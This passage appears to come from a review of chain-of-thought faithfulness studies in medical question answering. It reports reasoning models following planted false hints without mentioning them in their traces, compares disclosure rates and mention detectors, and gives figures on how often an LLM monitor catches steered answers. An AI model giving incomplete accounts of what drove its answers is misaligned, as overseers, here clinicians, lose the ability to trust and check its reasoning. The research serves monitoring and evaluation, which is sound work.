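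Linzmayer and Elhadad have some evidence that a hint can influence the answer through the written steps even when those steps don't mention it. They took 40 traces in which R1-14B had followed a false sentence without mentioning it, cut each trace at various points, and attached the first part to the same question with the false sentence removed. R1-14B then continued from each cut 30 times. If the written steps had no influence, it should have returned to its usual answer, but it chose the wrong option more often as it received more of the trace. For the typical trace, more than half of the continuations chose the wrong option once R1-14B had received about a third of the trace when the sentence was false evidence, and nearly three-quarters when it was an assertion.

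By Barez and colleagues' criteria, the answer depended on the steps, but the steps were incomplete. The rise came later for assertions, so the model may have reasoned fairly normally before shifting towards the asserted answer. R1-14B could also usually settle on its answers late, which the researchers can't rule out because they didn't run the same test on traces from unaltered questions. Forty traces from one small model can't settle the dispute, but they are evidence against the view that the remaining steps don't affect the answer when a model fails to mention a hint.

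### How the detector affects the rate

Studies disagree partly because they detect mentions differently. Afolabi and colleagues searched for set phrases such as "the hint suggests". This would miss "you told me the answer is B", and they call their rates lower bounds. Ji and colleagues asked a Qwen model whether the trace acknowledged using the hint. Linzmayer and Elhadad used GPT-4.1 with detailed rules, because a keyword search can't distinguish a restated false claim from correct reasoning on the same subject. In a check of 100 texts, a person agreed with GPT-4.1 on 97. In the other three, GPT-4.1 flagged a mention of false evidence and the person didn't.

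The rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 51% for Claude 4.1 Opus and 98% for gpt-oss-120b's traces don't show that models have become more candid, because the studies used different hints, examined different kinds of text and counted different things as a mention. Changing the detector can alter a result even when the traces stay the same, as it did for HuatuoGPT-o1 in Xu and colleagues' experiment with edited questions.

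### Uses of an incomplete trace

Barez and colleagues support using traces for communication and monitoring. They consider a trace useful even if it omits a mental shortcut, as long as someone validates the trace. A doctor can still check each medical claim in an incomplete trace and may find a false one.

A trace is also better at revealing an improper influence than at ruling one out. If it cites the patient's race to justify a low dose, a reviewer can investigate. Reading many traces helps because only one has to mention the bias. At a disclosure rate of 44%, the chance that at least one of five biased traces mentions the patient's sex is $1-0.56^5$, or about 94%. At 9%, five traces would reveal an age bias only 38% of the time, and twenty about 85%. These figures assume that each trace has an independent chance of mentioning the bias, which is optimistic if a particular model never does.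 Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a language model to question the biased versions and try to identify the bias. It succeeded most often with race and least often with age, and did better on versions whose traces mentioned the bias more often.

Hospitals could automate some of this reading. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, judge whether something other than the clinical evidence had steered an answer. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of normal answers. With a description of the warning signs, it caught these shares of the steered ones:

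| Text it read | Steered answers caught |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b's trace | 78% |
| R1-14B's trace | 41% |
| R1-14B's reply | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b's reply | 23% |
| GPT-5.4's reply | 19% |

Most alarms could still be false. If 50 of every 1,000 answers were steered, a monitor reading gpt-oss-120b's traces would catch 39 of them and wrongly flag about 48 normal answers. A monitor reading GPT-5.4's replies would catch 9 or 10 and also wrongly flag about 48.

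The monitor would probably perform worse in a hospital. The researchers wrote the list of warning signs after studying the same data. They also gave the monitor a copy of the case without the false sentence, so it could notice when a model cited something missing from that copy. In a hospital, the monitor would read the same contaminated record as the model. When staff suspect a particular influence, they can test for it more directly by running the case several times with and without it, even if the provider withholds the trace.
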